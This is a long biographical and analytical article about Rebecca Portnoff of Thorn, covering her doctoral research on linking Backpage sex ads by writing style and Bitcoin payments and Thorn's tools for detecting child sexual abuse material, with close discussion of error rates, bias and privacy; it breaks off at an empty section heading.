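# Rebecca Portnoff: from research on online crime and trafficking to leading data science and AI at Thorn

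## Education, career and present role

Rebecca Portnoff is a computer scientist who uses machine learning to combat child sexual abuse. She is Vice President of Data Science & AI at Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from such abuse. Police forces, abuse hotlines and technology companies use her team's software. She has a bachelor's degree from Princeton and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, both in computer science, and has been associated with Thorn since at least March 2016. Since 2024 she has also led Safety by Design, an effort by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human to get companies to develop generative AI that people cannot easily use to abuse children.

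### Thorn and the problem it works on

Thorn, founded in 2012, supplies online platforms with tools for finding abuse material in users' uploads, and investigators with tools for working through evidence and identifying children. It also publishes research and offers safety advice to parents and young people. Thorn's *2024 Impact Report* counted more than 60 companies using its detection tools. Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, joined more than a decade ago, according to the speaker notes for OpenAI's *Using AI to Protect Children Online* (2026).

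Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images, video or other records of the sexual abuse of a child. In the United States, online platforms report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. In her conference slides *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Portnoff (2025) put the number of suspected files reported at 450,000 in 2004 and more than 61 million in 2024.

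The total did not rise steadily between those two years. The abstract of Portnoff's talk *Engaging with ML/AI* gives over 88 million files for 2022, and Princeton Alumni Weekly gave over 100 million for 2023, so the 2024 count is well below the previous year's. The totals are not strictly comparable either, since the 2022 figure includes other files related to child exploitation as well as CSAM, and platforms can change what they look for and how they report it. The series is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. It is a better measure of workload, which is mostly how Portnoff uses it. Some of the files show children who are being abused now, and every additional file makes those children harder to find.

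On the Pondering AI podcast episode *Generating Safety Not Abuse with Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, Portnoff described three aims of Thorn's work: identifying victims sooner, stopping what she calls revictimization, and preventing abuse. Revictimization matters because survivors describe each new circulation of the images as a fresh trauma. She thinks the whole field lags on prevention because companies build ways to detect and report a new harm only after it appears.

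Thorn's detection tools work on abuse that has left a digital trace, but a good deal of abuse leaves none. In an interview for Thorn's *Meet the Team* (2023), Portnoff cited estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that about 1 in 4 girls and 1 in 13 boys in the country experience child sexual abuse. She added that someone the child or the family knows and trusts commits 91% of it. She said that almost every family and institution will have had to deal with the problem, and that what people do when a case comes to light matters a great deal.

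### Princeton and Berkeley

Portnoff graduated from Princeton in 2012 with an undergraduate thesis on machine learning and natural language processing. In her senior year she read *Half the Sky*, by the journalists Nicholas Kristof and Sheryl WuDunn, about human rights abuses against women and girls and the people working to end them. She finished the book wanting to join that work, but told Princeton Alumni Weekly that she had "little to no clarity" about what a computer scientist could contribute.

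At the time, Portnoff was choosing between graduate school and a corporate job, and the book indirectly led her to choose graduate school. In the interview *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*, from Forensic Focus, a trade site for digital investigators, she explained that graduate school looked like the easier place to find out what someone with her training could do. She began the PhD knowing which cause she wanted to work on, but she did not yet have a project.

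She told Thorn that she spent much of the first year or two cold-calling police officers, nonprofits and anybody else willing to talk, to find out what kind of technology would help them in their work. She learned how many forms the abuse takes, who was already working against it, and where technology helped or made matters worse. She has said that these conversations became her dissertation. Computer science students more often start from an open technical problem or an adviser's grant, and her unusual route to a thesis topic probably explains why her later work stays so close to investigators' daily work.

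In *Women in Tech*, a post she wrote for Thorn's blog while still a student, Portnoff (2016) said that she had no interest in building tools unless people used them to reduce human suffering, and that a PhD gave her the freedom to set up such projects herself. She also explained her motives in religious terms, citing the theologian Frederick Buechner's line about vocation as the place where a person's gladness meets the world's need.

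Her descriptions of the dissertation have shifted a little over the years, and the earliest is the broadest. In 2016 she described it as using machine learning and language processing to identify criminal elements on the "Dark Net", the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. In 2023 she described it as being about technology against "child sexual abuse, and other illegal activities online". In the Forensic Focus interview, in 2024 or later, she described it simply as what her team at Thorn does today.

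### How she came to Thorn

Portnoff has told this story in two ways. In the 2016 post, she wrote that the connection came through her church, not the tech world. She had been telling a friend there about her research, and the friend sent her to a sister who worked for NightLight, an anti-trafficking organization. The sister introduced her to a Thorn employee, who introduced her to Thorn's lead data scientist.

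Portnoff's later interviews don't mention the friend. In 2023 she told Thorn that the cold calls to nonprofits and police had connected her to the organization. She said that towards the end of her PhD she asked a police contact where a computer scientist could have the most impact, and he immediately answered, "Thorn. There's nowhere else like Thorn."

The accounts are compatible. NightLight is the kind of nonprofit Portnoff was calling in those years, so her talk with one of its employees belongs among the conversations she later described, even if it began at church. The police officer was answering a different question. In October 2023 Portnoff said that exchange had taken place seven years earlier, which puts it in about 2016. She was already a research fellow at Thorn by March of that year, so he can hardly have been telling her that Thorn existed. More likely he confirmed where she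 should work once she had her degree. The 2016 account is the better source for the details of the first contact, because she wrote it closest to the events and described each introduction that led to it.

### Positions at Thorn

Her first known title, given on that March 2016 post, was Thorn Research Fellow, which she held while still a doctoral student. After finishing her degree, she joined the staff as one of Thorn's first data scientists. She told Forensic Focus that she went on to build and lead the data science team.

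Much of that team's work is building classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. Thorn's best-known classifier sorts images and video into CSAM, adult pornography and harmless material. Classifiers are judged by their true-positive rate, the share of real cases they catch, and their false-positive rate, the share of other cases they wrongly flag.

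A classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates mean little without each other, and even together they can mislead when real cases are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform holds a million files, of which 1,000 are CSAM, and its classifier has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier will flag 990 of the 1,000 abuse files and 999 of the 999,000 others. Although both rates look excellent, about half the files sent to human reviewers are false alarms.

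An undated WPR page, *Rebecca Portnoff*, lists her as director of data science, probably an intermediate step. By October 2023 she was Head of Data Science. She also had that title when she spoke at AWS re:Invent, Amazon's cloud-computing conference, to an audience Thorn estimated at nearly five thousand. She still had it on 8 March 2024, when she gave the talk *Engaging with ML/AI* (2024) at a data science conference at Stanford. Three weeks later she led a webinar on generative AI and child safety, and Thorn's write-up, *AI and child safety* (2024), called her VP of Data Science. She therefore seems to have been promoted in March 2024. On 6 May, Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids* (2024) also called her vice president.

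Portnoff's title included the words "& AI" by September 2025, when they appeared on her conference slides. The AI Conference's biography for the same event, *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, omitted them, and one US government page calls her both head and vice president of data science within two lines. These differences seem to come from organizations reusing old biographies rather than from changes of job. The most recent biography, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*, dates from 2026 and gives her title as Vice President of Data Science & AI.

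As for what the job involves, she told Forensic Focus that her days divide between supporting her team and working with outside institutions.

### Outside posts

Portnoff's outside work has brought her four formal positions, but only her trusteeship at the Internet Watch Foundation carries legal responsibility for running an organization. The foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it taken down. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*, lists her as one of twelve trustees and gives her appointment date as 5 January 2026. The Commission defines trustees as the people who control a charity's work, management and administration.

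She also represents Thorn on the advisory board of AI for Safer Children, which helps police forces around the world use artificial intelligence in investigations of child exploitation. UNICRI, a United Nations research institute on crime and justice, runs the initiative with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates. UNICRI reported in *Advisory Board for the AI for Safer Children Initiative Convenes Virtually* (2021) that the board first met in March 2021. In an interview with Forensic Focus after the launch of Safety by Design in spring 2024, Portnoff said she had just joined the board and had not yet attended a meeting.

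Portnoff sits on the US National Advisory Committee on the Trafficking of Children and Youth, which advises the health secretary and the attorney general on the country's response to sex and labor trafficking of minors. An earlier committee, which ran from 2017 to 2022, had only sex trafficking in its name. The health department set up the present committee on 7 November 2024, under rules in the Federal Register's *Establishment of the National Advisory Committee on the Trafficking of Children* (2024). The health secretary chooses up to 25 unpaid members in consultation with the Justice Department. They must include survivors of both kinds of trafficking and one governor from each major party. The secretary draws the rest from several fields, including the technology industry.

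Judging by the member list on the Administration for Children and Families' *National Advisory Committee on the Trafficking of Children and Youth*, most of Portnoff's colleagues on the committee come from social services, medicine, law enforcement and survivor advocacy. One is a vice president of NCMEC. The committee's job includes recommending changes in law and policy and reporting on how well states follow earlier recommendations. The post may be temporary. The Federal Register's *Notice of Meeting; National Advisory Committee on the Trafficking of Children* (2025) mentions a 24-month period, which would have ended in November 2026 if the department counted from the charter and did not extend it.

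Portnoff's fourth and most technical position is on the technical design committee of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds open-source software for online safety. ROOST explains in *Safety for Everyone* that it wants such tools to be available to both small platforms and the largest companies. The committee helps set the direction of these software projects. ROOST announced its first members on 11 December 2025, for terms of 18 months. Portnoff's fellow members include engineers and safety managers from Bluesky, OpenAI, GitHub and Roblox.

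Shen wrote in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* that users had repeatedly pleaded for an openly licensed classifier for "novel" CSAM, meaning material that nobody has catalogued before. ROOST left it off the roadmap, which covers only what the organization is building itself. Portnoff's team at Thorn makes a classifier for novel CSAM, which platforms get through Safer, Thorn's product for the industry. She therefore brings the committee direct experience of what such a tool requires.

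### Recognition

According to the Internet Watch Foundation, Portnoff has been named to MIT Technology Review's "35 under 35" and Fast Company's "AI 20". MIT Technology Review says that for its annual list it looks for people younger than 35 whose technical work "promises to shape the coming decades". Fast Company selects 20 people in artificial intelligence each year.

Her biographies don't give the years, but the Fast Company honor appears to be from the 2023 or 2024 list. Portnoff's biography for the September 2025 conference already included it, and the magazine called the winter 2025–2026 edition of *AI 20* (2025) its third annual roundup. The Internet Watch Foundation also mentions coverage of her work by the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Forbes and the Associated Press.

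## Doctoral research on online crime and human trafficking

Four of the papers Portnoff co-wrote at Berkeley deal with online crime. The one on sex advertising and Bitcoin is closest to her later work at Thorn and got the most press attention. Its results are harder to interpret than they seem from the abstract.

### The webcam study

Some hackers take over a stranger's webcam, record them undressed, and threaten to publish the video unless they pay. Most laptops have a small light that comes on when the camera is recording. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee, Serge Egelman, Pratyush Mishra, Derek Leung and David Wagner tested whether people notice this light.

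The team gave 98 people ordinary tasks in a laboratory and switched on their webcams for ten seconds without warning. While working on the computer, 45% noticed the webcam's indicator light, compared with 5% while filling in a paper test in front of the computer. These figures are slightly inflated because they include people who picked the light from a list of possible events. When the team first asked an open question about anything unexpected, only 28% mentioned the light or the camera during the computer task, and nobody did for the paper one. In a follow-up experiment, the team added large symbols on the screen, and the figures rose to 93% for the computer task and 59% for the paper one.

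### Tools for reading criminal forums

The three later papers, all from 2017, apply machine learning to text. Criminals trade stolen data, hacked accounts and services on underground forums, which have far too many posts for anyone to read. *Tools for Automated Analysis of Cybercriminal Markets*, by Portnoff, Afroz and colleagues, describes software that finds the posts about transactions and extracts the product and price from each. The combined results give an overview of what the forum trades in. One case study compared the sale of hacked accounts in bulk with sales by users of their own accounts.

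Extracting the product is hard because a word like "account" may be the thing for sale in one post and a passing mention in the next. A program that looks for common product words therefore makes a lot of mistakes. The same eight authors wrote a companion paper on this step, *Identifying Products in Online Cybercrime Marketplaces* (2017). Durrett and Kummerfeld were its first two authors, and the others were Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, Portnoff, Sadia Afroz, Damon McCoy, Kirill Levchenko and Vern Paxson.

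The researchers studied four forums. Darkode dealt in malware and other criminal goods, Nulled in data-stealing tools, and Blackhat in techniques for manipulating search engines. Hack Forums covered hacking and computer gaming, along with goods unrelated to crime. They labeled the product words in 1,938 posts by hand and trained classifiers on them. On Darkode, their best model identified a correct product in 88% of posts, compared with 93% for human annotators and 62% for choosing the most frequent noun or verb.

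Those results come from a model trained and tested on the same forum. When Durrett and colleagues trained a model on one forum and ran it on another, its performance dropped sharply, and the standard techniques for adapting a model to new data barely helped. Analyzing a new forum accurately therefore probably requires labeling some of its posts by hand first. The same problem matters for the trafficking research, where the researchers hoped to follow people from one website to another.

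### Finding the author of an ad

Backpage was a classified advertising site with about 80% of the US market for online sex ads. Its ads for trafficking victims looked like those posted by independent sex workers, because traffickers didn't mention coercion and many wrote in the victim's voice.

Police and nonprofits told the researchers that they needed a way to group ads by their real owner. They considered it a strong sign of trafficking when one owner advertised many different women, in several states, at a high rate, but nobody can see that pattern by reading one ad at a time. Investigators had been grouping ads by phone number and email address, which criminals can change cheaply. In *Backpage and Bitcoin*, Portnoff, Huang and colleagues (2017) offered two other ways to group them. Danny Yuxing Huang was at UC San Diego, Periwinkle Doerfler and McCoy were at New York University, and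 Afroz was at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Portnoff developed the algorithm as part of her dissertation, according to Finance Magnates' *Blockchain AI Researchers Link Specific Bitcoin Wallets to Sex Workers*.

One of the two methods is stylometry, which infers from writing style whether texts have the same author. The program takes two ads and lists the words, word pairs, short runs of characters, parts of speech and proper names in each. For each kind of feature, it computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the ads share divided by the number that appear in either. If one ad uses 40 different words, another uses 50, and they share 30, they use 60 different words between them, so the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The program also compares where the line breaks fall. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, then uses these scores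 to estimate the probability that the ads have the same author.

The team had no list of ads with known authors to train the model on, so it used phone numbers and email addresses to group them. Two ads counted as the work of one author if they shared a phone number or email address, or if other ads connected their contact details. By that definition, 1.16 million ads from 2008 to 2014 had about 336,000 authors. The team removed exact duplicates and ads of fewer than 50 words, then built three data sets with no authors in common. Each contained 2,500 same-author pairs and 5,000 different-author pairs. Training on one set and testing on another gave an average true-positive rate of 89.54% and a false-positive rate of 1.13% (rounded to 90% and 1% in the abstract). A more conventional set of stylometric features wrongly linked about 17% of the different-author pairs.

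The test authors were all new to the model, so it can't have done well by memorizing particular people's style. The labels are a bigger concern, because some of the supposed false positives look like correct answers, such as two ads with identical text and different phone numbers, though one advertiser may have copied the other. The tool is also meant for people who change their contact details, but every same-author pair in the test came from people whose details still connected their ads. The paper does not mention removing those details from the text before the comparison, and a repeated phone number would make a match easier to find. The true-positive rate for people who are trying to hide could be much lower than 90%.

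### Why a 1% error rate matters

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 ads contains 499,500 possible pairs. If 1,000 of those pairs share an author, the tool would correctly link 900 of them at a 90% true-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would also link 4,985 of the other 498,500 pairs, so about 85% of its links would be wrong.

On the team's own test sets, the same classifier would be right about 97% of the time when it linked two ads. The figure is higher there only because a third of the test pairs had the same author, compared with one in 500 in the example. Portnoff and colleagues used twice as many different-author pairs as same-author pairs to reflect the real data, but the real imbalance is far greater.

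Grouping the ads makes the errors worse. In the example, each ad has about ten wrong links on average. If an investigator assumes that every chain of linked ads belongs to one owner, and the errors fall roughly at random, nearly all 1,000 ads end up in a single group. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of ads. The team's later collection of 741,275 ads contains about 275 billion pairs, so a 1% error rate would give around 2.7 billion wrong links.

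In their trial, the researchers instead used payment records to narrow the choice to a few ads, then used the classifier to pick the one most likely to have the right author. This avoids the many false links but makes the result depend heavily on the payment records. The procedure also picks the most likely candidate even when none is correct.

### Matching ads to Bitcoin payments

Visa and MasterCard stopped processing payments for Backpage's adult ads in July 2015. After that, advertisers who wanted paid features, such as moving an ad back to the top of the page, had to mail a check or use Bitcoin. As Fortune (2017) explained, Bitcoin keeps a public record of all transactions, which the researchers used to look for ads with the same payer.

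A Bitcoin payment spreads across the network within seconds and stays in a temporary pool, the mempool, until the network adds it to the permanent record, the blockchain. Many merchants wait for that second step, but Backpage did not. It usually posted the ad within a minute of seeing the payment, so the time on the ad was very close to the time of the payment. The team ran its own Bitcoin software and saved a copy of the mempool every minute, so it knew when each payment had first appeared.

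The team also had to know which payments went to Backpage and how much each ad had cost. Backpage used a payment company called GoCoin. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, had identified some of GoCoin's addresses, and the team found more by looking for the same pattern of transfers. About 70% of the resulting addresses were identified by that pattern alone, so some may not have been GoCoin's. The researchers also worked out Backpage's pricing rules and checked them by buying ads. They got the exact price for 24 of 25 ordinary ads, but left out sponsored ads because their prices changed too often.

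An ad and a payment counted as a possible match if they were within a minute of each other and within 2% in price. The team tested this on 11 ads it had paid for from one Bitcoin wallet. Eight matched only the correct payment. For the other three, the payment matched two ads, and the classifier chose the right one each time.

### The four-week trial

From 11 December 2016 to 9 January 2017, the team collected every adult ad on Backpage's US pages once an hour. About four fifths of the ads were free, so the payment-based method could not cover them. Of the 54,799 payments studied, 5,310 matched exactly one ad by timing and price, and 47,785 matched more than one.

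The researchers then looked for wallets that seemed to have paid for ads with different phone numbers or email addresses, since these could show that the ads had the same owner. They found 30. To check them, they read the ads' titles and accepted a connection only if two sets of ads had an identical title. In 20 of the 30 wallets, most of the supposed connections failed this test. One wallet appeared to link 17 sets of ads, but only two turned out to be related.

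This left 15 new "owners", each joining at least two sets of contact details. One appeared to link five seemingly separate businesses, four in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in northeastern Texas. All five advertised college-aged women from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Taiwan, and their ads cost $80 to $130 on average. An investigator would want to know about such a connection, but an identical title is fairly weak evidence of one, because advertisers can copy each other's titles as easily as the rest of the text.

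A second approach did worse. The team looked for wallets that kept receiving their own change, a sign that one person was using them repeatedly, and found 47 with at least two clean matches. If the matches were right, the ads from each wallet should have shared contact details, wording, location or type of service, but for 45 of the 47 they shared none of these. One of the two exceptions was the team's own wallet. After loosening the criteria, the researchers found four more wallets that fitted perfectly, but a shared phone number or email address already connected their ads.

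Portnoff and colleagues reported this failure and suggested several causes. A payment might have bought credit for later use, or might not have gone to Backpage. A middleman might have been paying for many advertisers, though the researchers thought that unlikely. Wrong matches seem the simplest explanation, since even a clean match meant only that one ad happened to fit the payment.

### From a shared author to trafficking

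If the grouping is right, whoever wrote or paid for all the ads in a group may be a trafficker, but could also be an agency or one of several women who work together and share the cost of advertising. Fortune treated payments from the same Bitcoin user as evidence of a larger organization, and so of likely trafficking. Inferring an organization from the payments is much safer than inferring trafficking from the organization. The trial did not confirm that any of its 15 owners was a trafficker, and the researchers had almost no ads that they knew to come from one. They described their results as leads that needed further investigation, which is more cautious than the paper's subtitle, "Uncovering Human Traffickers".

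Paying in Bitcoin did not show that an advertiser was a trafficker. Tits and Sass' *What the hell is going on with Backpage?*, written from sex workers' point of view, describes how they also relied on the site after the card companies withdrew, and how some then struggled to post at all. Portnoff and colleagues pointed out that police could trace an ad to a payment, then subpoena a wallet company for the payer's identity. This is useful against traffickers, but a false match could have serious consequences for independent sex workers, because the same steps would expose them and selling sex is a crime in most of the United States. Good grouping could also steer police away from people who advertise only themselves, and the researchers did want to separate voluntary from forced work.

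Classifiers that score ads directly for trafficking risk can pick up bias from their training data. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) drew on three years of work in Memex, a US defense research program. Its examples of trafficking came from a limited number of police contacts, while most of its other examples were sampled randomly from the whole collection. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the locations of the cooperating police forces as a sign of trafficking. In the paper's data, 57% of Backpage ads had a trafficking label, compared with 50% of ads from other sites, so the name of the website could also become a misleading clue.

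Portnoff's classifier avoids this problem because it learned from contact details rather than police cases. Bias can still enter when analysts decide which groups look suspicious. Several of the groups in the trial advertised Asian women or women new to the country. If analysts treat those features as warning signs in themselves, their mistakes will mostly affect migrants. Hundman and colleagues found that police wanted specific clues an investigator can check, such as movement between cities, rather than a single risk score.

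### After Backpage

Backpage closed its adult section on 9 January 2017, the day the trial ended. Portnoff and colleagues wrote that most of the ads had moved to the dating section, where advertisers still paid in Bitcoin. They added that their method would work with any currency that has a public ledger. The whole site went offline in 2018; Kejriwal and Gu (2020) reproduce its home page from before the shutdown.

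Backpage's closure hurt the method for linking ads to payments most. Besides a public ledger, the method needs a site that posts ads almost as soon as the money arrives, charges predictable prices, and uses a payment company whose addresses outsiders can recognize. Backpage happened to meet all of these conditions, but a successor could escape the method by delaying each ad for a random number of minutes.

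Stylometry needs only text, so it can still be used on other sites after one closes. When the paper came out, Portnoff spoke of checking whether the same pimp was behind a Backpage ad and a Craigslist ad. However, the team had tested the classifier only on Backpage, and the drop in performance between criminal forums is a reason to expect worse results on other sites. Researchers still use old Backpage ads to study authorship. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) links escort ads by writing style and states that this does not directly identify trafficking cases.

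It is unclear whether police ever used Portnoff's tools. According to the 2017 paper, three partners were each using some part of the work or planning to. They were Thorn, the nonprofit Global Emancipation Network and a company called Marinus. Several police contacts had "expressed a strong desire" to use the tools once they were available, so they were not using them yet. In NYU Tandon's *Follow the Bitcoin to Find Victims of Human Trafficking*, Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, praised this type of research as a way to find children faster. Her praise was not independent, because Thorn had helped to fund the project.

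By late 2017, more than 200 US law enforcement agencies had a similar tool, a search system from the Memex program. Hundman and colleagues credit it and related Memex tools with at least three trafficking prosecutions, but these results are not evidence that Portnoff's method worked in the field.

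## Building tools at Thorn to find abuse material

Thorn has built detection tools for each of the three aims Portnoff gives for its work. Classifiers help find victims sooner by picking out uncatalogued images, which may show a child the police don't yet know about. Hash matching helps stop revictimization by finding copies of known images so platforms can take them down. More recently, Thorn has built software to flag messages in which an adult seems to be grooming a child (winning the child's trust to abuse them), ideally early enough to prevent the abuse.

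There is far too much material for people to search unaided. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, online platforms sent in 61.8 million files that year, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. That is fewer than the 88 million in 2022 and the more than 100 million in 2023, but a person who spent one second on each file would still need almost two years without a break. Many of the files were copies, with only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos being unique. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

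### Matching known files

Hash matching finds copies of known CSAM. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains how the most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, works. The software shrinks a picture, turns it gray and applies a filter that brings out its main features. It then divides the result into sections and calculates simple statistics for each. Those numbers are the hash, and nobody can rebuild the picture from them. The software compares the hash with a list of hashes from known CSAM and flags the file if it finds a match.

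Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, told the US Congress that it wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. To keep the hash list accurate, NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Thorn's own method for hashing video has been in use since 2020. According to Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025), the software finds the visually distinct scenes in a video, hashes each one, and uses the set of hashes to represent the whole video.

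A hash list contains only files that somebody has already found and checked, so a new picture won't match anything on it. Portnoff told Forensic Focus that if platforms rely on user reports and manual moderation, a new picture can go undetected for weeks, months or even years. The delay matters because many of the children in known images are already safe, whereas a new image may show a child who is still being abused.

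### The classifier for new images

Thorn's classifier uses deep learning, so it learns the relevant visual patterns instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Of its three categories, CSAM and adult pornography are probably the hardest to tell apart. When Portnoff listed the errors that the team feeds back into training, all of them were files from one of these two categories that the classifier had put in the other.

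Thorn can't collect training images from the web, as developers of ordinary image classifiers can, because possessing CSAM is a crime and only certain organizations may legally hold it. The team trained the classifier partly on files reported to NCMEC and got other data through partnerships with those organizations. By 2022, the training data contained hundreds of thousands of images.

The restrictions also affect where the work happens. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, Thorn stores harmless training images in the cloud and trains the classifier on its own premises. Its engineers fix faults in the training software before they run it on the sensitive data. Customers receive the finished model.

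Thorn then relies on the classifier's users to find its mistakes. In an interview with Romig (2024), *You need to do safety by design*, Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, said that one of the first companies to try the classifier had staff review every image it flagged and tell Thorn whether it was right. The team regularly retrains the model on wrongly flagged files, CSAM that it missed, and newly confirmed CSAM. According to Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier*, this funder of child-safety projects gave Thorn $1 million over four years, and its support helped experts agree on standards for labeling the data.

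A person at the platform decides whether a flagged file is CSAM. US law requires companies to report such material to NCMEC once they know about it, but does not require them to look for it. NCMEC then passes the report to the police.

Cordua said that the trial company's first hit was a photograph less than a day old. Hash matching would have missed this image. Staff found hundreds more images of the same child in the account and called the police, who reached the family within 12 hours and arrested the father. Thorn also describes a hit at Flickr that led to 2,000 previously unknown images and the rescue of a child. The trial company was also a photo-sharing site, so the two accounts may describe the same case.

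### Detecting exploitation in text

Thorn added a text classifier to its product for platforms in 2024, and Spanish-language and grooming detection in 2025. According to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict*, the team trained the classifier on real conversations to estimate how likely a message is to involve child sexual exploitation. Among other things, it looks for sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and talk of access to children offline.

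The published description is thin, but an earlier tool that Microsoft developed with Thorn and several other companies shows roughly how such software can work. It rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into one probability. Each company chooses how high the probability must be before a person reviews the conversation. Microsoft reported 88% accuracy in its own use, but this figure is hard to interpret because a program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate if only one conversation in a hundred involved grooming.

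### Platforms and police

Platforms get all these tools through Safer, which Thorn launched in 2019. Its two parts are Safer Match, which compares hashes, and Safer Predict, which runs the classifiers. Safer works within a company's own storage, so the company doesn't have to send its users' files to Thorn. The moderation company Hive (2025) also offers Thorn's text classifier to its customers. In 2026 Thorn added labels that give reviewers more information about suspected files, to help them deal with the most serious ones first.

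A phone or hard drive seized by police may hold hundreds of thousands of files, with abuse images scattered among family photographs. Thorn's classifier sorts these files inside forensic software that investigators already use, including Griffeye and Magnet AXIOM. Thorn (2024) announced the Griffeye integration in February of that year, and Magnet Forensics' *Thorn's CSAM Image Classifier Now Integrated With Magnet AXIOM* describes the AXIOM integration. The current police version, Thorn Detect, came out in 2025 after trials that began in 2023.

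Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that 1,046 agencies in 40 countries use its police tools and that 89% of investigators said the classifier saved them time. Another Thorn page, *Here to help you find children faster*, puts the average saving at 32% of the time spent sorting files, based on 55 replies to a 2023 survey of users. That figure is plausible, but people who find a tool useful may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and users' estimates are much weaker evidence than a timed comparison.

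### What the counts measure

Thorn's figures for Safer come from its 2025 article and two 2026 publications, *Today, the internet is Safer* and *2026 mid-year update*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Files processed | Files flagged | Files processed for each one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 112.3 billion | 4.16 million | 27,000 |
| 2025 | 415.4 billion | 5.30 million | 78,000 |
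| January–June 2026 | 1,097 billion | 1.40 million | 784,000 |

In 2025, hash matching flagged 1.46 million files and the classifiers flagged 3.84 million. Thorn calls them all suspected CSAM, but the classifiers' figure counts predictions rather than confirmed abuse images.

The share of files that Safer flagged fell by about 90% between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Abuse material is very unlikely to have become that much rarer in a few months. Thorn reported 86 customer companies in both periods, so most likely one or more of them began scanning far more ordinary files. The number of files processed is therefore a poor measure of how much good Safer does.

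These figures don't show how many children were found. One child can appear in thousands of files, and many flagged files lead to no rescue. NCMEC's count of urgent cases is a little closer to that number. In 2025, NCMEC passed more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, but these came from all sources, so they don't measure Thorn's work.

### The AWS keynote and Portnoff's part

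The team gave its most prominent public presentation at Amazon's re:Invent conference in November 2023, when Portnoff joined Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, during his keynote. According to Thorn's *A milestone in tech for good* (2023), she began with the true story of a child whose rescue started with a detection by Safer, then explained how the team built the classifier and keeps improving it. She urged companies that host users' files to look for abuse material themselves. The talk was also good publicity for Amazon, which supplies Thorn's cloud services and says it gives Thorn credits to pay for them.

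Portnoff's own work is harder to separate from her team's at Thorn than it was at Berkeley, where the papers list their authors. According to AWS's biography from the time of the keynote, she was responsible for data science strategy across Thorn and for working with other departments to develop, deploy and maintain its machine learning. She told Safe Online that "our team built the CSAM Classifier". She clearly directs this work, but it is unclear how much of the classifier she designed herself.

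### How often the classifier is wrong

The best-known accuracy figure for Thorn's classifier is in the European Commission's 2022 assessment. The classifier can be set to a precision of 99.9%, meaning that 99.9% of the files it flags are CSAM. At that setting, it finds 80% of the CSAM in the test data. The Commission's only source is a footnote reading "Data from bench tests", which doesn't specify who ran the tests or what files they used.

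The choice of test files greatly affects the measured precision because, as with the Backpage ads, precision falls when real cases are rare. If half the test files were CSAM, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. On a platform with 100 abuse files among a million uploads, the same classifier would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 800 harmless files, so its precision would be 9%.

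Figures from actual use suggest it does better than this. Safe Online reports that the classifier screened over 1.9 billion files through Safer and flagged over 300,000. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.016%, a fifth of the rate in the example. These totals don't show how many of the flagged files reviewers confirmed, which is the number a platform would most want to know.

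Thorn acknowledged the trade-off in papers it wrote while lobbying European governments. The investigative outlet Follow the Money obtained the papers from Sweden after the Commission withheld or redacted several, and reported on them in *EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* (2024). In one, Thorn wrote that "no technology is completely infallible" and that companies decide how accurate they want their systems to be. A stricter setting flags fewer innocent users but misses more abuse.

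Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the outlet that even an error rate of 0.1% among flagged images could produce tens of thousands of false alarms a month in Europe. That would require tens of millions of flagged images a month, and Safer's classifiers flagged 3.84 million files in all of 2025. At 99.9% precision, fewer than 4,000 of those would be wrong. Shrishak's estimate looks too high for Safer's present use, unless its precision is much lower in practice than in the tests, but compulsory scanning across Europe would cover many more files.

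Thorn's main answer is that a person checks what the software flags and the model learns from its errors. Human review should prevent most false accusations, but as Shrishak pointed out, it also means that strangers may look at the private photographs of people who have done nothing wrong.

Even a correct match can give the wrong impression of a user's intent. EDRi (2023), a European network of digital rights groups, cites a Meta study of 150 accounts reported to NCMEC. Meta estimated that 75% of the users had shared the material without meaning to harm a child, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. Better classifiers would not solve this, because the files are CSAM whatever the user intended.

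An outside test would settle more of the argument about accuracy than Thorn's assurances can, but it would be difficult to run because most researchers can't legally hold the necessary images. A body such as NCMEC could run it, using files Thorn had not trained on. The test would also need repeating, because Thorn's engineers produced more than 220 model versions across 15 projects in 2025, and the Commission's figures are already more than four years old.

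### Private messages and European law

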